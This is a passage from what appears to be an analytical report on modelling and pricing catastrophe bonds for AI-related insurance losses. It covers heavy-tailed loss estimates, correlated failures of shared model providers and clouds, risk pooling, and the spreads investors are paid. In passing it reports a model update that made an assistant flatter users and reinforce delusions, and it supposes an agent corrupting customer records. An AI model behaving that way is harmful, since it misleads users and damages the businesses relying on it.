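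Henderson and colleagues' fit corresponds to an α of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. They lacked reliable dollar losses, so they measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. If dollar losses grew more slowly than the number of victims, for instance as that number to the power 0.7, α for dollar losses would be about 1.06 and the mean would be finite. They also could not rule out a lognormal distribution, in which very large events are rarer than under a power law.

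The uncertainty grows quickly for events larger than any in the data. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large as MOVEit would occur once in 206 years on average. When they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of their events, the estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years.

In the modelling for the Class A notes of Beazley's cyber bond, the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion was 0.98% and the expected loss on the layer from $1 billion to $1.4 billion was 0.82%. Solving the layer formula for α with these figures gives about 1. This estimate covers only a narrow part of one insurer's modelled losses, but investors have bought a bond based on that modelling.

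The next table applies each estimate to the example bond, still assuming one loss above $100 million every ten years.

| Losses measured | α | Expected loss between $1bn and $2bn |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses at single organisations | 0.6–0.7 | 1.5–2.0% |
| Insured cyber events, by number of victims | 0.74 | 1.4% |
| Bank operational losses, by line of business | 0.7–1.2 | 0.4–1.5% |
| Beazley's Class A notes, from the modelling | About 1 | About 0.7% |
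| Cybercrime complaints | About 1.2 | 0.4% |

The table is mainly a reason not to assume a light tail for AI losses. AI failures, like cyber incidents, spread through shared software and cost some victims far more than others. An α of 2 would need a specific justification, such as low policy limits. But the table isn't enough to choose between 0.7 and 1.2, and the expected loss differs by a factor of nearly four between them.

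A risk with an α below 1 can still be suitable for bonds. Chen and Wang report values of around 0.7 for some windstorm losses and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, the perils that investors know best. But hurricane modellers, unlike AI-risk modellers, can also use physics and a long record of past storms to estimate how often the attachment point is reached.

### Claims, experts and scenarios

Trout and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give exact dollar costs, which makes it hard to estimate expected loss from past incidents. Better records exist for outage bonds. Leung and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish status pages and accounts of what went wrong. A modeller could use these to estimate how often a service fails for two, four or eight hours and extrapolate to 24. But long outages are rare, and the records cover only a few years.

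Where AI data is missing, a modeller can use a loss from elsewhere. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses Knight Capital as its example of an extreme loss from an autonomous agent. Faulty software at the trading firm sent erroneous orders that cost it more than $460 million. The example shows that automated decisions can cost a company that much, but not how often they will.

Past attacks can also be misleading because attackers choose their targets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes attackers who want money from those who want to cause harm. Attackers who want money tend to hit individual companies, while those who want to cause harm have reason to attack shared systems. Suppose attackers who want money never cause more than $300 million of losses in a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that a saboteur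 disables a major AI service and causes $1.5 billion of losses. There is then an 82% chance that 20 years of claims would include no sabotage. A Hill estimate based on claims without sabotage would reflect only the losses from attacks for money and miss the event that triggers the bond.

The paper proves that the worst years in such a model consist entirely of sabotage, whatever the criminals do. This result follows from the paper's assumptions, and someone still has to supply the 1%. The argument is also weaker for accidents such as a faulty update, because nobody chooses where they happen. Still, it shows why more data of the same kind may not improve the estimate.

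When a probability is missing, a modeller might ask experts how often they expect losses above $100 million and above $1 billion, and calculate α from the ratio. Suppose two experts agree that losses above $100 million come once in ten years, but one expects losses above $1 billion once in 50 years and the other once in 200. The first estimate implies an α of 0.70 and an expected loss of 1.54%, and the second an α of 1.30 and an expected loss of 0.31%. Neither expert has seen enough AI disasters to know which estimate is better, and ten years without a billion-dollar loss would hardly help to decide between them.

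Scenario models are more detailed. The modeller chooses an event, such as a faulty update to a foundation model, and works out which insured companies use that model, how long each is disrupted and how much income it loses. The modeller then applies the terms of each policy to calculate the insurer's total loss. Beazley built such a model for systemic cyber losses. Its scenarios include a software supply-chain attack and self-propagating malware, and its inputs include profit margins and the share of daily revenue a company loses.

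This method suits AI because it doesn't need data from a past disaster. It can also show a sponsor which assumption matters most, for example whether customers can switch to a second AI provider within an hour. It is weaker at estimating frequency. A careful modeller might estimate the loss from a 48-hour outage at $1.4 billion, but would usually have to rely on judgement to decide whether such an outage happens once in 30 years or once in 300.

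Loss estimates for cyber scenarios also vary widely. Henderson and colleagues cite early exercises whose estimates ranged from 0.2% to 2% of gross domestic product. A later study applied a single method to six extreme scenarios and estimated losses from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. Part of that range is justified because the scenarios describe different events.

Tests of AI systems could narrow some of these gaps. Trout and colleagues propose using performance evaluations to estimate how often a system fails in normal use, and red teaming, in which testers try to break it, to find out how bad a failure could be. But even a large test can miss rare failures. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would make about 300 serious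 errors daily. Most would cost little, but the test would not show which one might cost a billion dollars.

Trout and colleagues are encouraged by nuclear power, where they say insurers were estimating accident risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite having very little data. Those insurers used engineers and causal models, which trace how the failure of one component leads to the next. But a reactor runs for decades with much the same design. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development and learning from use at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents, so a causal model of an AI system could be out of date before the bond that relies on it matures.

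The most credible estimate for a first bond would probably take the size of the loss from scenarios and the frequency of ordinary outages from service records, and rely on experts for what neither source covers. Banks have experience with such combinations. Malavasi and colleagues note that the Basel II rules required banks with their own operational-risk models to use internal losses, external losses, scenario analysis, and information about their business and controls.

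### When the risk changes before the bond matures

Many catastrophe bonds last three years. Suppose the expected loss on an AI bond is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third. Investors who assumed the first-year rate applied every year would expect to lose about 3% of their principal over the term, when the expected loss is close to 7%.

A yearly doubling is not an extreme assumption. Trout and colleagues report that an index of incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Use grew much faster, by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the bond's expected loss depends on the total number of large losses rather than the rate per use. The index also covers many kinds of incidents, most far too small to affect a bond, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

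Losses may also become larger as companies give AI more valuable work. If every loss in the earlier example doubled, the bond's expected loss would rise by a factor of 2^α, which is 4 if α is 2 but only about 1.7 if α is 0.8. General growth in losses makes less difference when the tail is heavy because very large losses are already relatively common.

Catastrophe bonds often deal with changing risk through an annual reset. Each year the modelling firm reruns the model with the sponsor's current policies. Under the contract, either the attachment and exhaustion points then move to restore the original expected loss, or they stay fixed and the spread changes. In the example with 1%, 2% and 4%, moving the points would return the expected loss to 1% at the start of the second and third years.

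Raising the attachment point to keep the expected loss constant leaves the sponsoring insurer with more of the losses. If large AI losses became twice as frequent each year, the attachment point of the earlier bond, with α at 1 and an expected loss of 0.69% on $1 billion of cover, would have to rise from $1 billion to $2.4 billion in the second year and $5.3 billion in the third. That may be reasonable if losses are more frequent because the insurer has sold many more policies, since it also has more premium income and probably more capital. But if its policies are the same and AI has become more dangerous, the insurer loses most of its useful protection just when it needs it. It might prefer to keep the original layer and pay a higher spread.

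A reset also depends on the modeller noticing the change. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes how loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) rose by an average of 30 percentage points across American cyber insurers in 2019, when the use of rented ransomware spread rapidly and a serious Windows vulnerability called BlueKeep came to light. CyberCube's team saw claims rise during the year, but insurers as a group recognised the scale of the problem only when the annual accounts appeared in early 2020.

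CyberCube's current model gives a 25% chance that loss ratios will be at least 10 points above plan in a given year, and a 10% chance that they will be at least 20 points above. CyberCube puts the chance of another 30-point rise in the low single digits. These figures mostly concern ordinary claims, which rarely reach a bond's attachment point. For catastrophes, the model has a separate "High" frequency setting for periods when attacks become easier or attackers less cautious, and CyberCube suggested in 2026 that Claude Mythos might have caused both. The company added that AI would also help defenders, though nobody yet knew how much.

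An annual reset can't protect investors from a change that comes soon after it. If the expected loss is 1% a year in January and doubles at the start of March, investors face an expected loss of 1.83% for that year while the spread still reflects 1%. The contract could add a reset after a specified event, such as the release of an AI model that can attack most widely used software. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to recognise such a model, and the sponsor would have to accept less cover or a higher price within weeks of its release.

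## Estimating losses that strike many policyholders at once

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Together, these losses can use up a catastrophe bond's principal even when no single claim is large, so a modeller has to find out what the insurer's customers have in common.

### What policyholders share

To an underwriter, a chain of dental clinics and a freight broker look unrelated, but both may use the same AI model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the foundation models behind over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one provider's model could quickly reach every product built on it. Deliberate changes could cause widespread losses too. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change after users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. A provider can also withdraw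 a model that many businesses rely on.

The 80% figure is the three providers' combined market share, not an estimate of losses. It doesn't show each provider's share or how many of their customers would lose money if a model failed. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this dependence, so an insurer would have to ask its own customers.

Companies with different AI providers may still depend on the same cloud. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Shared software can also expose many companies to the same flaw. Researchers found one that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Many agents also connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, so a weakness there could affect agents built on competing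 models.

Cryptography is the most widely shared technology. Banks, shops and software companies rely on the same few methods to encrypt data and to prove that an update is genuine. If attackers had a practical way to break one of these methods, they could rob companies that have no supplier in common, so an insurer could not protect itself by spreading its customers across several AI providers.

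A single appeal ruling could also raise the cost of claims under many policies at once, for example by making companies liable for their AI agents' mistakes. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

A model failure may cost less than the market shares suggest. Trout and colleagues say most application developers keep a second provider ready as a backup. Each provider also runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and companies usually patch flaws quickly. However, a backup helps only if it has enough spare capacity when thousands of customers switch to it at once.

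For now, insurers mostly avoid the problem by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, cited by Leung and colleagues, explained that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but not a provider's mistake that produces "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

### One hundred firms and one model

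A simple example shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year.

If the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is about 1 in 13 million, so a bond that starts to pay at $100 million would almost never be triggered.

Now suppose that all the firms use the same AI model and half of each firm's risk comes from that model failing. There is a 0.5% chance a year that the model fails and all 100 firms claim, which costs the insurer $1 billion. Each firm also has a 0.5% chance a year of a separate loss. The insurer's average loss is still $10 million a year, but the chance of losing $100 million or more has risen to 0.5%, more than 60,000 times what it was before.

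An insurer that checked only its average loss would not notice a difference, and 20 years of claims would probably not include a failure of the model.

The insurer might try to reduce the risk by splitting the firms equally among three providers, each with an independent 0.5% chance of failing. One failure would then cost about $330 million instead of $1 billion, but the chance that at least one provider fails would be about 1.5%. The next table compares this with two cases that relax these assumptions. In the first, the providers serve 60, 25 and 15 of the firms. In the second, a fifth of each provider's risk comes from a cause that stops all three, such as a failure in a cloud service they share.

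| What the firms share | Chance that losses reach $100m | Chance that losses reach $400m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One provider | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Three equal, independent providers | 1.5% | 0.0075% |
| Three independent providers with 60, 25 and 15 firms | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Three equal providers with a partly shared cause | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The average loss is $10 million in every row. Splitting the firms equally among providers makes losses above $400 million much rarer, because two providers would have to fail in the same year. But it makes losses of $100 million to $330 million three times as likely.

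### Where to attach the bond

With one provider, the insurer loses either very little or about $1 billion, so moving the attachment point from $100 million to $800 million would leave the investors' chance of a loss at 0.5%. The sponsor should not expect a discount for the higher layer, so it may as well cover whichever part of the loss it can least afford to pay.

With three equal providers, the best attachment point depends on which event the sponsor wants to cover. A bond covering losses from $100 million to $300 million would pay in full whenever one provider failed, and its expected loss would be about 1.5% a year. A bond that attached at $400 million would pay only if two failed in the same year. It should be much cheaper, but the sponsor would have to bear the loss from a single provider's failure, which is more likely.

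The low risk of the higher bond depends on two assumptions that may not last. One is that the providers fail independently. In the table, if a fifth of their failures have a shared cause, a $400 million loss becomes 14 times as likely and a $100 million loss slightly less likely. Investors in the higher bond should therefore care much more than investors in the lower one about whether providers share clouds and software.

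The other assumption is that the insurer's customers stay evenly spread across AI providers. Suppose the bond attaches at $350 million, just above the cost of a single provider's failure. If the largest provider grows from 34 of the insured firms to 40, its failure would cost $400 million. The investors' yearly chance of a loss would jump from about 0.03% to 0.5%, even though no AI system had become less reliable. The contract could limit how much of the portfolio may depend on one provider, or require a new estimate when the shares change.

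Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, propose a way for insurers to control those shares. Their model treats ordinary years, with isolated claims, separately from a stress event in which one cloud provider fails and every customer that uses it suffers a loss. For a given average loss, the insurer chooses the mix of providers that minimises

½ × variance of losses in ordinary years + λ × losses in the stress events.

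The number λ reflects how concerned the insurer is about a common failure. Without the second term, an insurer that sets premiums in proportion to expected losses has a reason to favour customers of unreliable providers, because those customers pay higher premiums. It could end up with too many customers who depend on the same unreliable provider.

This method suits an insurer deciding which new customers to seek, but it cannot be used to price a bond. Lopez and Nkameni leave out the probability of a failure on this scale because they consider it impossible to evaluate accurately. An insurer can assess whether it would survive an event without knowing how likely the event is, but an investor paid a spread to bear the risk needs the probability.

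### Why ordinary correlation misses the danger

A bond investor needs to know how often two losses are extreme in the same year. A modeller might try to capture common causes by measuring the correlation between losses, but correlation is a broader measure. It describes how closely two quantities move together on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Tail dependence is the chance that one loss is extreme, given that another is, as the threshold for "extreme" rises. Two models with the same correlation can have very different tail dependence.

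Suppose the yearly AI losses of two insurers have a correlation of 0.5. In one model, the losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In the other, half of each insurer's losses come from shared events that cost both the same amount, and the rest are independent. The table shows the chance that the second insurer has a loss at least as rare as the first insurer's.

| How rare the first insurer's loss is | Normal model | Shared events |
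|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 13% | About 50% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 5% | About 50% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 2% | About 50% |

In the normal model, the link between the two insurers' losses weakens as the losses become more extreme, so a reinsurer that relied on this model would think covering both insurers was fairly safe. With shared events, half of the first insurer's worst years are also among the second's worst, however extreme the losses are.

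Heavy tails also make correlations between losses unreliable. If the tail index α is 2 or lower, the losses have infinite variance and their correlation is undefined. Most estimates of α for cyber losses are well below 2. An analyst can still calculate a correlation from past data, but the largest one or two events will largely determine the result.

Modelling the common causes of these losses directly is usually better than relying on a single correlation figure. The modeller lists the shared AI models, cloud services and software, records which policyholders use each, and estimates the probability that each will fail. Those probabilities may be poor guesses, but investors can examine and dispute them more easily than a correlation figure.

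### When pooling makes the risk worse

Insurers normally share large risks, often through reinsurance. Sharing does little against a failure that strikes every member of the pool. If the loss distribution has a heavy enough tail, sharing can increase the danger even when losses are independent.

Suppose ten insurers each have a 1% chance a year of an AI loss above $1 billion, enough to ruin that insurer. If they pool their losses and each pays a tenth of the total, an insurer's share exceeds $1 billion only when the total exceeds $10 billion. With heavy tails, this usually happens because a single loss exceeds $10 billion.

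Since a loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, but any of the ten insurers could have it, pooling multiplies the chance of ruin by about 10 × 10^(−α). For n insurers,

chance that the average exceeds x ≈ n^(1−α) × chance that one loss exceeds x.

| Tail index α | Chance that a given insurer loses over $10bn | Chance that each member's share exceeds $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
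| 1.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 2% |

If α is 1.5, pooling losses among ten insurers cuts each insurer's risk of ruin by about two thirds. If α is 0.7, pooling doubles that risk, and if one insurer is ruined, all ten are ruined in the same year. With 100 insurers and α still at 0.7, each insurer's risk would be four times as high as without a pool.

The formula is an approximation for very large losses. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves a stronger result, that the average of independent losses from the same Pareto distribution with α at or below 1 is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum. When α = 1, for example, a single loss has a 10% chance of reaching ten times its minimum size, while the average of two such losses has an 11.5% chance. Pool members pay less when their own disaster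 happens, but they also pay for everyone else's, and with tails this heavy the second effect is larger.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, use heavy tails to explain why insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe even when the industry has enough money. In their model, a large enough reinsurance market could share the risk fully. But insurers have limited liability, and a small pool can leave its members worse off than no pool. No insurer wants to join until many others have, so the market never forms. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency might have to coordinate insurers.

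In the results above, "riskier" refers to how often losses exceed a given amount. Pooling normally keeps the average loss the same and reduces the variation around it, but that comparison does not work when the average is infinite. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) argues that the surprising conclusion comes from this change in what "risk" means. That is a fair point, but a bond investor or an insurer close to ruin still needs to know how often losses exceed a fixed amount.

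Dependence doesn't always make pooling worse. If ten insurers always have identical losses, pooling changes nothing, because the average equals each insurer's own loss. Pooling independent losses increases risk when α is below 1, so it is worse than pooling identical ones. *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks* (2017) examines this puzzle.

### How a cap restores the benefit

Real losses have limits, and a low enough limit makes pooling useful again. Suppose no insurer in the pool of ten can lose more than $6 billion. The total can then exceed $10 billion only if at least two insurers have large losses in the same year. With α at 0.7, the limit reduces the chance that each member's share exceeds $1 billion from 2% to less than 0.1%, which is less than a tenth of the chance that an insurer would lose that much alone.

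Whether pooling helps depends mainly on how the largest possible loss compares with the amount the whole pool can bear. If each loss is capped at $20 billion, each member can bear $1 billion, and α is 0.7, a pool of up to about 20 insurers would increase the chance of ruin. A pool of 30 would reduce it, because one capped loss could no longer ruin every member. This can create a trap, since the first 20 insurers have no reason to join unless they expect others to follow.

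*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* proves part of this rule. Holding equal shares of several independent losses, rather than one whole loss, raises the chance that the total exceeds any given amount up to the cap on a single loss. The proof doesn't cover amounts above that cap.

Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, give a much more demanding condition. For two risks with α at 0.85 and a loss that a single risk exceeds only 1% of the time, the cap must be almost 2,700 times that loss before their method guarantees that pooling hurts. They warn that their bounds are rough and that the true figure may be considerably smaller, so their result does not show that the problem is a mere curiosity. They also studied risks that can produce gains as well as losses. For the one-sided losses that insurers face, the newer proof needs a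 cap of only twice the loss.

Nuclear insurance suggests that caps work in practice. Chen and Wang cite estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents, yet American insurers have pooled nuclear liability since the 1950s. They can do so partly because each policy has a limit and federal law caps the industry's total liability for an accident.

The limits on today's AI policies are low enough for ordinary pooling to work. In the earlier example of 60 policies with a limit of $25 million each, no single claim could cause a catastrophic loss, but the failure of a model that all the customers used could. For an insurer like this, accumulation matters much more than the heavy tail of individual claims.

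Bond investors can lose only their principal, so a fund that puts 1% of its money into an AI-risk bond can lose only that 1%. Bonds can therefore spread a risk that insurers would find dangerous to pool. But if the fund put 1% into each of 20 such bonds from different insurers, and all the bonds depended on the same foundation model, it could lose 20% of its money in one event.

Spreading AI risk across many insurers can make them more likely to fail together. Suppose three insurers each cover the customers of a different AI provider, and a provider's failure would ruin its insurer. If the insurers instead share all the customers equally, each pays a third of the loss from any failure. All three survive if they can afford that share, but otherwise any one provider's failure ruins them all. *Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) models this trade-off and finds that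 society can be better off when insurers share less risk and are less likely to collapse together.

### What CrowdStrike tested

The best-known shared software failure is the CrowdStrike crash of 19 July 2024. The company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but its customers' staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Delta Air Lines needed several days to restore its flights and estimated its loss at about $500 million.

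Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Swiss Re's Matterhorn Re bond would have begun to pay at $9 billion, six times the top of that range. No cyber catastrophe bond is known to have paid out because of the crash, and Beazley sold another $210 million of cyber bonds that September.

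Insurers did not cover a large part of the economic loss, because some companies had no suitable cover and others recovered before their waiting periods ended. A bond's losses therefore depend as much on how quickly companies recover as on how many are affected.

Lopez and Nkameni's model makes this precise. Suppose a service is down for T days and a company's backup starts after U days and restores a share s of its business. Once the service returns, the company needs V more days to get back to normal, and its losses fall steadily during that time. With a backup that starts before the service returns,

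days of business lost = T − s × (T − U) + (1 − s) × V ÷ 2.

If a two-day outage is followed by one day of recovery, a company whose backup starts after half a day and restores 80% of business loses 0.9 days of business, compared with 2.5 days if it had no backup. If an insurer covered 1,000 such companies at $1 million a day, the outage would cost it $900 million with backups and $2.5 billion without. A bond that attached at $1 billion would pay nothing if the companies had backups, although the number of customers affected would be the same.

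CrowdStrike's update was available for little more than an hour, so nearly all the cost came from the recovery. An AI failure could be cheaper if customers only had to wait for the provider to restore the previous version of its model. It could cost much more if an agent had spent a week corrupting customers' records, because they would first have to identify the corrupted ones.

The crash is encouraging for holders of cyber bonds, who lost no principal despite its enormous reach. But it is a single event in which the fault was obvious, the solution was known within hours and most data survived, so it is very little evidence of how often a worse failure might happen.

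### More attacks or one common failure

Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks* reports that insurers currently treat AI as a multiplier of familiar cyber losses, not as a separate kind of risk. It also reports CyberCube's view in 2026 that this approach may need to change. AI helps attackers move faster, sometimes fast enough to disrupt a company before it can detect and contain them. If AI also becomes essential to companies' daily operations, CyberCube expects that modellers will need explicit scenarios for failures of chips, cloud services and model providers.

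These are two different dangers, and CyberCube similarly distinguishes a jump in localised losses from a change in the level of catastrophe risk. In the example of 100 firms, suppose AI makes separate attacks five times as frequent, giving each firm a 5% chance of a $10 million loss. The insurer's average loss rises from $10 million to $50 million a year. The chance that its losses reach $100 million rises to 2.8%, but the chance that they reach $400 million is still practically zero.

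A failure shared by many policyholders has the opposite effect. It can leave the average at $10 million while creating a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion loss. An insurer facing more separate attacks mainly needs higher premiums or aggregate cover, while one facing a shared failure needs per-occurrence cover.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access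 in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

This looks mostly like an increase in separate attacks, but the same tools could also help someone attack a shared provider. Breach counts would barely reflect a rise in that risk, because a failure at a shared provider would probably still be too rare to occur during the period they cover.

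## Setting the price investors are paid

Beazley's first publicly marketed cyber bond had a modelled expected loss of 1.26% a year and paid investors a spread of 13%. The difference of 11.7 percentage points compensated them for risks and costs that the expected loss does not include. Investors would want similar compensation, and possibly more, for an AI-risk bond.

A spread has four parts:

spread = expected loss + charge for model uncertainty + charge for novelty and illiquidity + charge for losing money when other investments fall.

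Nobody publishes the parts of the price separately, because a sponsor and its investors only have to agree on the total. Separating them is still useful because they change for different reasons. Investors will charge less for novelty as they buy more bonds of the same kind, but they will charge less for uncertainty about the model only if somebody learns more about the risk. If AI disasters tend to coincide with falling share prices, investors will keep charging for that even once the bonds are familiar.

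### Uncertainty, novelty and illiquidity

Suppose one modelling firm puts an AI bond's expected loss at 0.5% a year and another puts it at 3.5%. An investor who trusts them equally would use the average, 2%. But most investors would rather own a hurricane bond for which both firms had estimated 2%. An investor who gives the pessimistic firm three quarters of the weight would want 2.75% for the AI bond, which includes a charge of 0.75 points for uncertainty.

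It can be sensible for investors to lean towards more pessimistic estimates of the risk. The sponsor knows its own policies better than they do, and it has more reason to sell a bond when the model underestimates the risk. Buying many AI bonds doesn't protect investors from such a mistake, because an error in a widely used model would make all of the bonds riskier than they looked.

Part of the charge for novelty covers the cost of learning about a new risk. A fund that has never bought AI risk has to pay analysts and lawyers before its first purchase. If they cost $100,000 and the fund buys $5 million of a three-year bond, that is about 0.67 percentage points a year. On a $50 million holding, it would be 0.07 points. Early AI bonds would probably be small, so this cost could matter.

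Illiquidity is the difficulty of selling early at a fair price. An investor with a 10% chance each year of having to sell at five points below fair value loses half a point a year on average. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital* draws on interviews with nearly half of the ILS market, conducted shortly before the first cyber catastrophe bonds were issued. It points out that the older market provides little evidence of how much liquidity matters, because catastrophe bonds and collateralised reinsurance, which is harder to sell, have tended to grow at each other's expense as market conditions changed.

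### What Beazley has paid

Beazley's bonds give the best public record of how investors price a new technological risk. The figures below come from Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-1)*, *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-2)* and *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-3)*, and from the directory entry for the 2026-1 deal.

| Bond | Priced | Layer of Beazley's losses | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
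|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-1 | December 2023 | $500m–$800m | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
| 2024-2 | May 2024 | Probably $500m–$800m | 1.26% | 13.25% | 10.5 |
| 2024-3 | September 2024 | $800m–$1.2bn | 0.93% | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| 2026-1 Class C | December 2025 | $500m–$600m | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| 2026-1 Class B | December 2025 | $600m–$1bn | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| 2026-1 Class A | December 2025 | $1bn–$1.4bn | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

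The fifth bond, which Artemis reported on 23 November 2026, had no publicly known final price by early December.

The fairest comparison is between the first bond and Class B of the 2026-1 deal, because their expected losses are almost the same. The spread fell from 13% to 9% in two years. Investors' compensation net of expected loss fell by about a third, from 11.7 percentage points to 7.7.

Beazley was also in a stronger position by the second of these sales. In December 2023 it increased its first bond from $75 million to $140 million, but paid the top of the price range it had suggested to investors. In December 2025 it increased the whole deal from $200 million to $300 million and still paid the bottom of the range for Class A and less than the range for Class C.

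The rating agency AM Best noticed the same decline and suggested that the novelty premium might be shrinking. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that AM Best also found that the multiple on Chubb's cyber bonds fell from 6.7 in 2024 to 5.4 in December 2025. The newer bond provides annual aggregate cover, which might have been expected to pay more. Publicly marketed cyber bonds still paid much higher multiples than property catastrophe bonds, which averaged 2.97 in 2025.

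Another explanation, from AM Best, is that Beazley and Chubb had taught investors about their portfolios and were open about their modelling, pricing and exposure. If that is right, the uncertainty charge fell along with the novelty charge, and a new sponsor might not get the same price. Insurers and reinsurers also had plenty of capital, so sponsors had less need to accept expensive offers from bond investors.

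The lack of losses should have had little influence, just as two quiet years were weak evidence about Cumulus Re's trigger. The first PoleStar Re notes matured on 7 January 2026, according to the Bermuda Stock Exchange's *Delisting of PoleStar Re Ltd Series 2024-1* (2026), and no payout had been reported. Even if the true chance of a loss had been five times the modelled 1.71% a year, there would still have been an 84% chance of two years without one.

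Investors were keen on cyber bonds even at the start. Dey reported that the insurer AXIS received more orders than it needed for its two-year bond of November 2023 and so could lower the spread to 9.75%. A high spread on a first AI bond would therefore not necessarily mean that investors disliked it, because the sponsor might have chosen to raise more money instead of pushing for a lower spread.

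### Why remoter layers pay higher multiples

Class A pays the lowest spread of Beazley's three 2026-1 classes but the highest multiple. A simple line fits the three prices fairly well:

spread ≈ 5% + 2.8 × expected loss.

Only the second part depends on the modelled risk. Dividing the line's spread by expected loss gives a multiple of 2.8 + 5% ÷ expected loss, which rises as expected loss falls. Three points are too few to establish a general rule, but they show why a multiple from one layer can be misleading for another. Applying Class A's multiple of 8.5 to a bond with an expected loss of 2% would give a spread of 17%, but Class C, with an expected loss of 2.05%, pays 10.5%.

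The extra five points make sense if investors worry that the model omits some disasters. If the modeller overlooked an attack with a 0.5% chance a year of causing more than $1.4 billion of losses, adding it would raise the expected loss of every class by about 0.5 points. That is an increase of 25% for Class C but about 60% for Class A, which looks safer.

Investors also have to put up the full principal, however unlikely a payout is. A fund that has promised its clients a return of several percentage points above Treasury bills can't fill its portfolio with bonds that pay 1%, even if the modelled risk is tiny.

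This matters for an AI bond because its sponsor may be tempted to raise the attachment point until investors stop worrying. On Beazley's line, halving the expected loss from 2% to 1% lowers the spread only from about 10.5% to 7.7%, so the sponsor would give up half of its expected recovery to save little more than a quarter of the spread.

### When the payout comes in a market crash

Two bonds with the same expected loss can warrant very different spreads, because investors need more compensation for losses that come when their other holdings are also falling. A Florida hurricane bond might lose its principal in a year when shares are rising, while a bond on the failure of a major AI system might lose it just as the investor's technology shares are falling.

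*Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) examines securities built from pools of corporate debt, whose safest-looking slices would default only in a severe economic downturn. Investors who looked only at the probability of default, as credit ratings encourage them to do, were paid far less for the risk than they would have been on other securities with similar payoffs. Buyers of an AI bond could make the same mistake if they compared its multiple with that of a hurricane bond and ignored the economic conditions in which each would fail.

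A standard calculation gives a rough idea of how large the charge should be. Suppose an investor holds all her wealth in shares and considers buying a very small amount of a bond with a 2% chance of total loss. Let d be the fall in shares if the bond pays out. The calculation also needs her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes more valuable as she gets poorer. With a value of 4, the worth of an extra dollar after the fall, compared with a dollar in a normal year, is

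k = (1 − d)^−4.

If shares fall 30%, k is about 4.2. She therefore counts each dollar the bond loses in that year about 4.2 times. Converting these weights back into probabilities gives

risk-adjusted probability = 0.02 × k ÷ (0.02 × k + 0.98).

The result is 7.8% for a 30% fall. The smallest spread she will accept is also 7.8% if she receives the coupon whether or not the bond pays out, as she would if the loss came at the end of the year. The table adds two less extreme cases.

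| Fall in shares when the bond pays out | All wealth in shares, risk aversion 4 | Half in shares, half in cash, risk aversion 4 | All wealth in shares, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 24.6% | 6.1% | 7.5% |

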